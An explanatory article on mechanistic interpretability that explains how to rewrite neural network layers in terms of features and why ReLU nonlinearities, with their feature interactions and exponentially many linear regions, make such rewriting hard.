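# Rewriting a neural network in terms of features, and the obstacle posed by ReLU

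## What it means to describe a network in features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An automatic training process sets its constants, called weights, so its builders know the formula but not why the weights have the values they do. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes the field from other kinds of interpretability by its aim of uncovering the precise causal mechanisms that lead from inputs to outputs. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the binary file and the network's architecture as the machine that runs it.

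Someone who reverse engineers a program wants to recover its variables, name them, and find the code that computes each one from others. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a slide talk, shows an image-recognition network as a list of variables such as is_window, is_wheel and is_car, each followed by an equals sign and a row of question marks. Researchers call these variables features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents in its intermediate values. They hope to replace the question marks with short expressions in other features. This is routine algebra for some parts of a network, but it becomes difficult at ReLU, a simple function in the middle of many layers.

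### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A multilayer perceptron layer, or MLP layer, takes a list of numbers x (a vector) and returns another vector y:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants. Each row of W₁ produces a weighted sum of the inputs, and adding the corresponding constant from b₁ gives the pre-activation of one neuron. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). It acts like a gate that is on when the pre-activation is positive, passing it unchanged, and off otherwise, giving zero. W₂ then combines the neurons' values into the output.

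The original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used ReLU (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), but most current models use smoother variants. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, which gives a rounded ReLU. SwiGLU, used in Meta's Llama 3, computes two linear functions of the input, applies z·sigmoid(z) to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other, number by number. ReLU is the easiest of the three to reason about, and the difficulty it causes also arises with the other two.

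A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers transform each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so after any number of layers the vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of the layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between all the layers.

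Although the layers' outputs add up in the residual stream, the layers themselves are not linear functions of their inputs. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, works through the case of a researcher who adds a vector v to the residual stream at one layer. The final vector does not simply shift by v, because every later MLP layer receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. Normalisation steps, which rescale each vector by its own size, are the other main source of nonlinearity.

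### Features as directions

Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that a network represents features f₁, f₂ and so on, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on for a given input, by the vector a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is the fixed direction of one feature. The vector is a linear function of the strengths, but the strength of a feature such as "this image contains a car" is a very nonlinear function of the pixels. A feature's direction can coincide with a single neuron, in which case the neuron's value is the feature's strength, or it can involve many neurons.

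The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite two findings in its favour. Simple linear classifiers find many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour as predicted. They also list counterexamples, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. We discuss more basic objections to using features as units later.

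Given features at two layers, the proposal is that each feature in the later layer should be a short function of a few features in the earlier one. The historical example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020). In one of its middle layers, they found a neuron that responds to cars. Its large incoming weights came from neurons for windows and neurons for wheels. Windows raise the car neuron's value when they appear at the top of the image patch it covers, and wheels raise it when they appear at the bottom. The weights therefore define the car feature as a short function of the window and wheel features.

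The same project put this way of reading weights to a harder test. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, built from earlier neurons for lines and simpler curves. *Zoom In* listed seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. The most demanding was to set all the weights by hand from the supposed algorithm and check whether the result behaves like the original. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that hand-made curve neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of curvatures and orientations. The companion article *Curve Detectors* argues that if every neuron and every set of connections had a meaning, there would be a path to reverse engineering the whole network.

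In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 has no neuron that detects only cars. The network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues point out that when one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight combines 25 connections that can't be examined separately. Working with directions instead of neurons is meant to avoid this problem, and the method is exact for linear layers.

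### Rewriting a linear layer

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no ReLU:

y₁ = 2x₁ − 2x₂
y₂ = 2x₁ − x₂

The four weights mean little as they stand. Now suppose that the layer's input represents windows by the direction (2, 1) and wheels by the direction (1, 1), and that its output represents cars by (1, 2) and houses by (1, 1). These directions are made up for the example, but the algebra works for any choice in which neither pair lies along one line. Feeding in the window direction gives (2, 3), which is one unit of car plus one unit of house. Feeding in the wheel direction gives (0, 1), one unit of car minus one unit of house. So the layer is

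car = window + wheel
house = window − wheel

A window is evidence for both a car and a house, while a wheel is evidence for a car and against a house. We can check the rewritten formulas against the original ones using an input with windows at strength 3 and wheels at strength 2. This input is the vector 3·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 1) = (8, 5), for which the original formulas give y = (6, 11). The rewritten formulas give car = 5 and house = 1, which correspond to the same output, 5·(1, 2) + 1·(1, 1) = (6, 11).

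Mathematicians call this a change of basis. If the columns of a matrix D are the input directions and the columns of a matrix E are the output directions, the layer W becomes E⁻¹WD. This loses no information, because the inverse matrices undo the change exactly. Elhage and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you apply any invertible matrix M to a network's word vectors, and M⁻¹ just before the weights that use them, the network behaves identically even though the individual numbers in the vectors have changed. No set of coordinate axes is special in such a space, so a researcher can choose axes that mean something.

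Several linear layers in a row are no harder to rewrite in terms of features than one, because their matrices multiply into a single matrix. This also limits the usefulness of a purely linear network, since it can compute only what a single matrix can, however many layers it has.

### Virtual weights and sums of paths

Layers in a transformer communicate by adding to the residual stream, so the same multiplication works between layers that are far apart. If an early layer writes to the stream with the matrix W_out and a much later layer reads from it with the matrix W_in, the product W_in·W_out gives the effective strength of every connection between the two. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They aren't stored in the network's files, but can be computed from the weights stored there.

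The 2021 paper used this to decompose small transformers completely, but it simplified them drastically, using only one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. It also set aside constants and normalisation, treating them as minor. A model with no layers at all turns a token into a vector with an embedding matrix W_E, and the vector into scores for the next token with an unembedding matrix W_U. The whole model is then the product W_U·W_E, a table of which token tends to follow which.

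One attention layer adds several attention heads, small units that each copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head has a pattern A, where A_ij is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and a matrix W_OV that determines what the head copies. Multiplying everything out gives the scores at position i as

scores_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W^h_OV W_E t_j

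where t_j stands for the token at position j and h runs over the heads. A product of layers has become a sum of paths, each of which starts at a token and ends at a prediction. The first term is the direct path. Each of the others describes what one head contributes.

This expansion made individual weights readable. For each head, one table lists which earlier tokens a given token attends to, and another lists which next tokens become more likely as a result. Elhage and colleagues used the tables to identify behaviors such as copying a word from earlier in the text, as well as errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its two tables cannot store combinations of three tokens separately. In a two-layer model, they traced a more general form of copying to a pair of heads. One head records which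 token came before each token, and the other uses that record to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The pair worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help.

Attention is also nonlinear. The pattern A depends on the input through a function that turns scores into shares, so the sum of paths is linear only when the patterns are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues studied the patterns separately by running the model once to record them, then again with the recorded patterns frozen. They had no comparable method for the MLP layers, which they wrote they could not treat the same way because of GELU. They called leaving these layers out a major weakness, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

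### When there are more features than dimensions

The change of basis above had two features in two dimensions. A real network may store more features than the space has dimensions, along directions that are close to perpendicular but not exactly so. This is called superposition. The residual stream is an obvious place to expect it, because Elhage and colleagues estimate that by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

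Superposition can produce false readings, called interference. Consider three features represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is present, at strength 1, measuring along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU after the measurement corrects this by turning −0.5 into 0, but when two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that few occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* supports this with experiments on small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Purely linear networks always kept only as many features as they had dimensions. Networks with a ReLU at the output stored more when features were usually absent.

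Superposition means the change of basis can't simply be inverted, because a vector with two entries does not uniquely determine three feature strengths. This happens even in an entirely linear layer, so it is a separate problem from the one ReLU poses, although the two often occur together. Barez and colleagues also caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. It predicts neurons with several meanings, but such neurons can arise in other ways.

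The standard tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to write an activation vector h as approximately Dz. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions, several times as many as h has entries, and z holds their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. An SAE provides candidate variables for describing the network's computation, but it doesn't show how to compute one variable from another, because it describes the activations at only one place in the network.

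### Four tests for a full rewriting

Many results in this field explain part of some behaviour. To judge how close they come to the original hope, we need a standard for complete success. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set the demanding standard that a full explanation should be an algorithm that runs from input to output and is essentially equivalent to the one the network implements. Four tests follow from this standard and from the reasons for wanting an explanation.

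The rewriting has to cover the whole computation, but work on circuits tends to keep the large weights and ignore the rest. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their curve detectors had many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. They also calculated some of the weights they displayed by multiplying two matrices and ignoring the ReLU between them. Neither omission undermines the finding that these neurons detect curves, but a full rewriting would have to account for both the smaller weights and the ReLU.

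A description of a network in features has to be faithful, which means that it should match the original network's outputs and respond to changes as the network does. Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to show why matching outputs is not enough. For each training example, one could create a separate small set of weights that produces the right output on that example and is switched off on all others. Together, these sets would reproduce the network's behaviour on the training data perfectly. But they would form a giant lookup table, which one could build without examining the network's internals and which would fail on new inputs.

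The description must be much shorter than the weights. For a one-layer attention-only model, the expansion into paths is exact and covers everything, but it is far too long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's table of effects has around 2.5 billion entries. A head with 64 dimensions, a common size, needs only two matrices of 50,000 by 64 to store the same table, or 6.4 million numbers. The expansion makes each number meaningful but multiplies the quantity of numbers by several hundred. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the result to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

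Finally, the description has to hold for all inputs. Identifying which features mattered for one sentence is much easier than describing how features depend on each other in general, and explanations of single sentences do not automatically combine. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a condition under which they would. If one set of components explains the output on a first input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. The lookup table may fail this condition, because nothing prevents its entries from interfering when several are switched on. Attribution graphs, a popular kind of diagram that records how strongly each feature influenced each later one, are also not full explanations. The Goodfire paper says that the network's output cannot be computed from its graphs alone.

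Any one of these tests is easy to satisfy at the expense of the others. The raw weights, for example, are complete, exact and valid for every input, and fail only because they are too long. In practice, a description can satisfy each test to a greater or lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short description that leaves out very small contributions is not perfectly faithful, but think the loss of accuracy is usually worth it.

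The linear parts of an MLP layer can in principle be rewritten in terms of features. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, once the attention patterns are fixed, each neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the tokens, and each neuron's effect on the output scores is linear too. Virtual weights describe both of these steps completely, but they can't describe the ReLU between them, because ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately. If two neurons have pre-activations 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the same pair is described by its sum and difference, 2 and 4, applying ReLU to those numbers changes nothing, and they translate back to 3 and −1. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes, as it would not in a linear layer. If directions for windows and wheels enter such a layer and a direction for cars comes out, the problem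 is to find what function of the window and wheel strengths gives the car strength, and how short that function can be.

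## How features interact inside a ReLU neuron

Suppose a window feature contributes a to a neuron's pre-activation and a wheel feature contributes b, where each contribution is the feature's strength times its weight into the neuron. In a linear layer, their combined effect would be the sum of their separate effects. With ReLU, this is not always true. For example, if a = 3 and b = −2, then ReLU(a + b) = 1, but ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) = 3. The two agree when a and b have the same sign. When the signs differ, the sum of the separate effects is too large by the smaller of |a| and |b|, which is 2 here.

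Contributions with the same sign can also combine non-additively, because a neuron adds a constant and usually other inputs before applying the ReLU. For example, a car neuron might compute ReLU(window + wheel − 1), where each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). Its output is 0 for a window or a wheel alone, but 1 for both together. This is the logical AND of the two features, which cannot be written as a sum of separate effects from each.

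### The pairwise interaction term

Let c stand for everything else in the pre-activation, meaning the constant and the contributions of all other features. The interaction between the two features is then

ReLU(a + b + c) − ReLU(a + c) − ReLU(b + c) + ReLU(c)

This is the effect of adding b when a is present, minus the effect of adding b when a is absent. For the car neuron, a = b = 1 and c = −1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

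The interaction is zero whenever the gate is in the same state in all four cases. With a = b = 1 and c = 5, the interaction is 7 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 0. With c = −5, all four values are zero. Two features interact at a ReLU only if adding or removing them flips the gate, which depends on c. As c increases with a and b fixed at 1, the interaction is zero until c = −2, rises to 1 at c = −1 and returns to zero at c = 0. A third feature that changes c can therefore create or remove the interaction between windows and wheels, so the three features have a three-way interaction.

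The usual calculus measure of an interaction is a second derivative, but ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it does not exist. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) therefore replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, when computing the explanation. Taking differences between outputs, as in the expression above, avoids the problem without changing the network.

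### Ten inputs and 1,013 terms

The same idea extends to sets of any size. Write f(T) for the neuron's output when exactly the features in the set T are present. The interaction term of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of features in S. Mathematicians know this as inclusion-exclusion or the Möbius transform. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes the result as the effect of the set after subtracting whatever its smaller subsets already explain. Adding up the terms of all sets whose features are present gives back the neuron's output exactly. The expansion is therefore a complete rewriting of the neuron as a list of rules of the form "if all of these features are present, add this much".

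Inclusion-exclusion also gives the interactions in a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − 1), where every x is 0 or 1. If k features are present, the output is k − 1, except that with no features it is 0 instead of −1. The output is therefore a linear function of the inputs plus a correction of 1 when no features are present. For any set of two or more features, inclusion-exclusion cancels the linear function and leaves only the correction, with the sign (−1)^m, where m is the number of features in the set. Single features therefore get a coefficient of 0, pairs get +1, triples get −1, sets of four get +1, and so on.

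For n = 3, the expansion is

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

With one feature present, all the products are zero, which matches 1 − 1. With two present, one pair contributes 1, which matches 2 − 1. With all three present, the pairs contribute 3 and the triple subtracts 1, giving 2, which matches 3 − 1.

Ten features form 1,024 sets. The empty set and the ten single-feature sets have terms of zero, and the other 1,013 sets each have a term of magnitude 1. When all ten features are present, these terms partly cancel to give the correct output, 9. Keeping only the terms for small sets would shorten the description but disrupt this cancellation.

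| Largest sets kept | Output with all ten features present |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | −75 |
| 4 | 135 |
| 5 | −117 |
| 6 | 93 |
| 7 | −27 |
| 8 | 18 |
| 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 |

Keeping sets of up to five features makes the answer worse than keeping only pairs. By contrast, a neuron that squares its input never multiplies more than two features together, however many are present. With ten features, (x₁ + … + x₁₀)² expands into ten squares and 45 products of pairs. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) note that ordinary activation functions typically introduce interactions of all orders. They cite this difference as a reason to build networks from bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions and so produce only pairs.

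### The count depends on the vocabulary

The ten-input neuron follows a simple rule. It counts the features that are present, subtracts one, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Writing this rule takes 1,013 terms only if every term has to be an AND of features. If OR terms are also allowed, eleven terms are enough, because the output is the sum of the ten features minus an OR term that equals 1 when any of them is present. OR is a natural extension, since *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with presence and absence swapped.

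One could also use an algebra in which ReLU is a basic operation. A commenter on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a post about networks that use only polynomial functions, suggests algebras in which taking a maximum replaces addition. The post's author replied that this would accommodate more standard nonlinearities but would probably make the networks harder to interpret, because the available tools come from ordinary linear algebra.

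The size of the terms also depends on the starting point. The expansion above starts from an input with no features and adds them. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* starts from a function's average output, then adds the individual contribution of each input, then those of pairs, and so on. If each of the ten features is present half the time, independently of the others, starting from the average shrinks each of the 1,013 interaction terms from 1 to 1/1,024. The neuron is then almost linear, because the formula k − 1, with no ReLU, is right for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible inputs.

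A sum of separate effects of feature combinations is a natural way to describe a neuron, but it can be extremely long even for a very simple one. A large number of terms therefore does not prove that a neuron is hard to describe. The format still matters because a list of connections between features is effectively such a sum, and because the short formula for one neuron does not automatically give a short formula for the features that a whole layer computes.

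### What one feature contributes

In a linear layer, a researcher can work out a feature's effect from the weights once, and the answer holds for every input. At a ReLU, removing a feature may switch the neuron off, which also removes the effects of the other features that were keeping it on. The effect of one feature, or any subset of them, therefore can't be combined with the effects of the rest to recover the output. ReLU is non-compositional because knowing what one part of the input does requires knowing the whole input. According to *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), compositional understanding requires interactions that are explicit and computable. A ReLU neuron's interactions are computable in principle, but there may be exponentially many of them, and any one may vanish when something else changes.

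Interactions between features are especially clear when one has a negative weight. If the ten-input neuron has an eleventh input, z, with a weight of −9, the pre-activation can't exceed 10 − 1 − 9 = 0 when z is present. The output is then always zero, and none of the other ten features has any effect. The expansion needs a matching term that includes z to cancel each of the original 1,013 terms, which brings the total to 2,026. A researcher who studied only inputs without z would have an account of the neuron that was correct for those inputs but failed once z appeared.

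This general argument does not imply that every neuron in a trained network is this entangled. If a neuron's gate stays on for nearly all the inputs that matter, the neuron is nearly linear on them, and parts of real ReLU networks come close to decomposing in this way. But a method that relies on such parts does not explain the rest of the network.

### Dividing the credit

If a feature's effect depends on which other features are present, there is also no single right way to measure how much of an output it caused. For example, the car neuron outputs 1 when a window and a wheel are both present. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, which suggests that each caused all of it, but adding either one to an empty input leaves the output at 0, which suggests that each caused none of it.

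The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, settles such cases by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. It gives the window and the wheel half each, and its shares always add up to the total. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that this division is unique only because it satisfies three conditions together. If any one condition is dropped, other divisions also satisfy the remaining two.

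A fair division can also mislead about what the model does. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with independent features that average zero, evaluated where all three equal 1. The output is 3, and each feature receives a share of 1. Yet changing X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of making the same change to X₁, so someone who used the shares to predict the effect of an intervention would get it wrong.

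*Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the usual conditions no longer determine a unique set of scores once interactions, such as the pair X₂X₃, receive scores as well as individual features. Two older indices restore uniqueness by adding a rule about how the scores of larger sets follow from those of smaller ones, but their scores no longer add up to the model's output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a more general result about methods that assign one number to each feature. It covers methods whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline and which treat each feature as if it were on its own where features do not interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, meet both conditions. The theorems show that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, one can't conclude that using such scores is better than random guessing at tasks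 such as identifying spurious features. This limitation doesn't apply to the full interaction expansion, which is long but keeps all the information about the function.

### When few features are active

Sparsity can greatly shorten the expansion. A term contributes only when all its features are active, so if at most k of a neuron's input features are ever active together, terms for sets of more than k features can be dropped. For example, if at most three of the ten features above are ever active together, the expansion needs 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 165 terms, and at most four of them are nonzero for any one input. If at most two features are ever active together, pairs alone give an exact description.

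Some methods find such short expansions without computing every term. A direct calculation for a function of n inputs needs 2ⁿ evaluations. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm in *Learning to Understand* (2024) recovers a function with K nonzero terms from a number of samples that grows in proportion to K times n. In several examples, the algorithm's descriptions were up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley values with the same number of terms.

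In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best model trained to describe a language model's MLP layers in sparse features had about 79 of them active at once, so k ≈ 79. That is a tiny fraction of a large dictionary, but 79 features have about 6 × 10²³ subsets. This sparsity helps only if most active features contribute little to any particular neuron.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how concentrated the features' contributions to each neuron are. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. The researchers trained one with 1,536 features, about 20 of them active at a time, on a small language model that writes simple stories. On average, the largest contribution made up only about 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Keeping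 only the largest contribution to each neuron in one layer retained about 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered.

They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on all but the largest contribution at each neuron. This raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, the largest contributions alone retained 63% of the recovered performance instead of 10%. A stronger penalty concentrated the contributions further, but the full reconstruction then recovered only half as much of the model's performance in that layer. The amount of mixing at a neuron therefore depends partly on which features researchers use to describe the network.

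The 10% figure does not directly measure the trouble that ReLU causes, though, because a purely linear neuron with 20 inputs would also perform badly after losing 19 of them. The penalty has the same limitation, since it counts every smaller contribution as an interaction. By the exact formula, contributions of 5 and 4 to a neuron with nothing else in its pre-activation do not interact at all, since 9 − 5 − 4 + 0 = 0. The same study provides better evidence by comparing the penalty with a standard measure based on Shapley values, which tracks how the outputs of ReLU-like functions change as features are added. By that measure, the penalty did shift the neurons' outputs from interactions to the effects of single features. Calculating the measure exactly takes an exponential amount of computation, so the researchers used sampling and stopped at pairs, assigning all interactions among three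 or more features to those pairs.

Trained networks may also have fewer large interactions than the worst case. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reports that high-order interactions were usually close to zero in the networks tested. These were interactions between a network's inputs, such as words, in their effect on its final output. Interactions inside individual neurons could still be large, because their effects on the output could be small or cancel across neurons.

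### Smooth functions and fitted polynomials

The smoother functions GELU and SwiGLU also make features interact. Near zero, GELU is approximately

GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.4z²

The squared term produces pairwise interactions. There is no cubic term, so the next correction involves z⁴. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) uses this to build squares out of GELU neurons by scaling their inputs close to zero, and then builds products of two numbers from those squares.

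When contributions are small, a GELU neuron has almost only pairwise interactions. If three features each add 0.1 to a pre-activation that starts at zero, the interaction of each pair is about 0.0079 and that of the triple is about −0.0002. But if each adds 1 to a pre-activation that starts at −1, as in the ReLU example, the values are 0.68 and −0.41. These larger inputs move the pre-activation across the whole bend in the GELU curve, so the neuron behaves much more like a ReLU. Similarly, SwiGLU is close to half the product of two linear functions for small inputs, which has only pairwise interactions, while for large inputs its gate is almost fully on or off.

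Even when the exact function has interactions of every order, a polynomial fitted to it may approximate it well, because the fitted coefficients can adjust to make up for the missing terms, unlike those of an expansion that is simply cut off. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the best-fitting polynomial for an MLP layer with ReLU, GELU or gated units, assuming the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution or a mixture of several. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits and found that a quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs.

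The approximations also predicted how the network would respond to changes in the images. When Belrose and Rigg removed the ten directions, out of 784 dimensions, that the fitted linear function used, the ReLU network's accuracy fell to near chance, though people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that a low-order description can capture much of a ReLU layer's behavior. But digit recognition is an easy task, the network had a single hidden layer, and an average over typical inputs can hide large errors on rare ones. There is also little room to improve a poor quadratic fit by adding higher orders. The number of coefficients grows so fast that Belrose and Rigg consider pairs the highest order feasible to compute analytically for layers with tens of thousands of dimensions.

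### Redwood Research's attempt

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to split whole language models into terms of different orders. It never published the work, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt studied how small models with two to four layers compute whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". This choice accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's prediction error. Greenblatt thinks other researchers tend to pick behaviours that look easy to explain, and wanted to avoid that.

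The method rewrote a model as a sum of terms. First-order terms described how each earlier word affected the prediction by itself, second-order terms described the additional effect of pairs of words, and so on. Greenblatt then read large amounts of web text to work out what the terms did, and tried to simplify them or set them to zero. Greenblatt found a very large number of small heuristics. Individual words pushed the prediction one way or the other, second-order terms partly corrected for this, and some effects depended on details such as capitalisation. Greenblatt saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine learning model.

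The terms were also difficult to compute efficiently. By the fifth order they were enormous products of matrices, and the team spent much of its effort on software to handle them. Greenblatt eventually concluded that the approach was probably not the right strategy because it is "just not native to the way that models work".

ReLU-like functions can't be the whole explanation for this failure. Greenblatt found that the method worked better on custom models built from polynomials, where some decompositions were easier, but got only "moderately far" even with those. Some of the other models the team examined had attention layers and no MLP layers. If a choice between two words depends on hundreds of weak cues, a faithful description will be long even when every cue acts independently.

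Stacking polynomial layers also creates high-order interactions. One layer that squares its input produces terms of order two, a second raises the order to four, and ten such layers reach order 1,024. In the comments on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, the post's author accepts that Redwood's way of analysing models would fail on polynomial networks too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

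## Writing a ReLU network as a set of linear pieces

A ReLU is nonlinear only because its gate can switch. Once we know which gates are on for an input, each ReLU simply multiplies its pre-activation by 1 or 0. Let G be a matrix with these ones and zeros along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The MLP layer is then exactly

y = W₂G(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Multiplying this out gives a single matrix, W₂GW₁, applied to x, plus the constant W₂Gb₁ + b₂. The formula holds for every input that produces the same G. These inputs form a linear region, inside which a change of basis works just as it does for a linear layer. If D holds the directions for windows and wheels, and E those for cars and houses, the connections between the features are E⁻¹W₂GW₁D. The connection from windows to cars is the sum, over the neurons that are on, of each neuron's weight from windows times its weight to cars.

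Stacking layers doesn't change this. The matrices multiply into one, as in a purely linear network, and the constants combine, so applying A₂ and c₂ to A₁x + c₁ gives A₂A₁x + A₂c₁ + c₂. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, derived the formula for networks of any depth and described the shape of the regions. Once the earlier gates are known, each pre-activation is a linear function of the original input plus a constant, so requiring it to be positive confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. Together, these requirements define a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which may extend to infinity in some directions.

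Chu and colleagues wanted explanations that match the network exactly and don't vary erratically. Other methods could give very different explanations for two images that look the same. Their method, OpenBox, computes the matrix for a polytope and uses it to identify which parts of the input dominate the classification there. Every input in a polytope gets the same explanation, but two similar images on opposite sides of a boundary can still get different ones.

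### A layer with two neurons

Consider a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This computes |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between the two numbers. When x₁ is larger, only the first neuron is on, G has the diagonal (1, 0), and y = x₁ − x₂. When x₂ is larger, the diagonal is (0, 1) and y = x₂ − x₁. Both neurons are off when the inputs are equal, and they are never both on.

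The connection from x₁ to the output is therefore +1 in one region and −1 in the other. No single number is right for both, and their average, 0, is wrong in each. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the best linear fit to this layer is a constant. A rule from one region also fails when a change is large enough to move the input into the other region. At the input (2, 5), the rule x₂ − x₁ correctly gives 3. If x₁ then increases to 8, the rule gives −3, but the layer still outputs 3.

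### Counting the regions

Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of gates, but with only two inputs most of these combinations can't occur. Each neuron's boundary is a line in the plane of inputs. The nth line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines cut it into at most n stretches, and each stretch splits one existing region in two. Starting from a single region, ten lines therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions.

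The same argument in more dimensions shows that n neurons with d inputs have at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For ten neurons and two inputs, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

The count stays low when a layer has few inputs, but layers in language models have many. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is the full 2ⁿ. A ReLU layer the size of those in GPT-2 small, with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, could have more than 10⁷⁴⁸ regions. Ten trillion tokens of text could fall in at most 10¹³ of these regions, so a list compiled from data would miss almost all of them.

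Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the same two inputs, so a second layer of ten neurons can cut each of the 56 regions into as many as 56 pieces, giving up to 3,136 in total. With ten such layers, or 100 neurons, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁷ regions.

These are upper limits, but the number of pieces does grow exponentially in some networks. The function 1 − 2|x| needs two neurons and folds the number line at zero. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 neurons and produces 1,024 linear pieces. A single layer of 20 neurons on one input produces at most 21 pieces. As with the 1,013 interaction terms of the ten-input neuron, the list of pieces is much longer than the simplest description of the function, which is "fold the line ten times".

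A complete list of regions and their matrices meets three of the four tests for a full rewriting, because it covers the whole computation, matches the network exactly and holds for all inputs. It fails the fourth because it is far too long. A single region's matrix is manageable, but it describes the network only for inputs in that region.

### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using these regions to build explanations. One reason was that a direction's meaning can depend on the length of the vector. In a purely linear network, doubling an activation vector doubles everything computed from it, so the top prediction stays the same. With ReLUs, doubling the vector may switch some gates. When they scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah.

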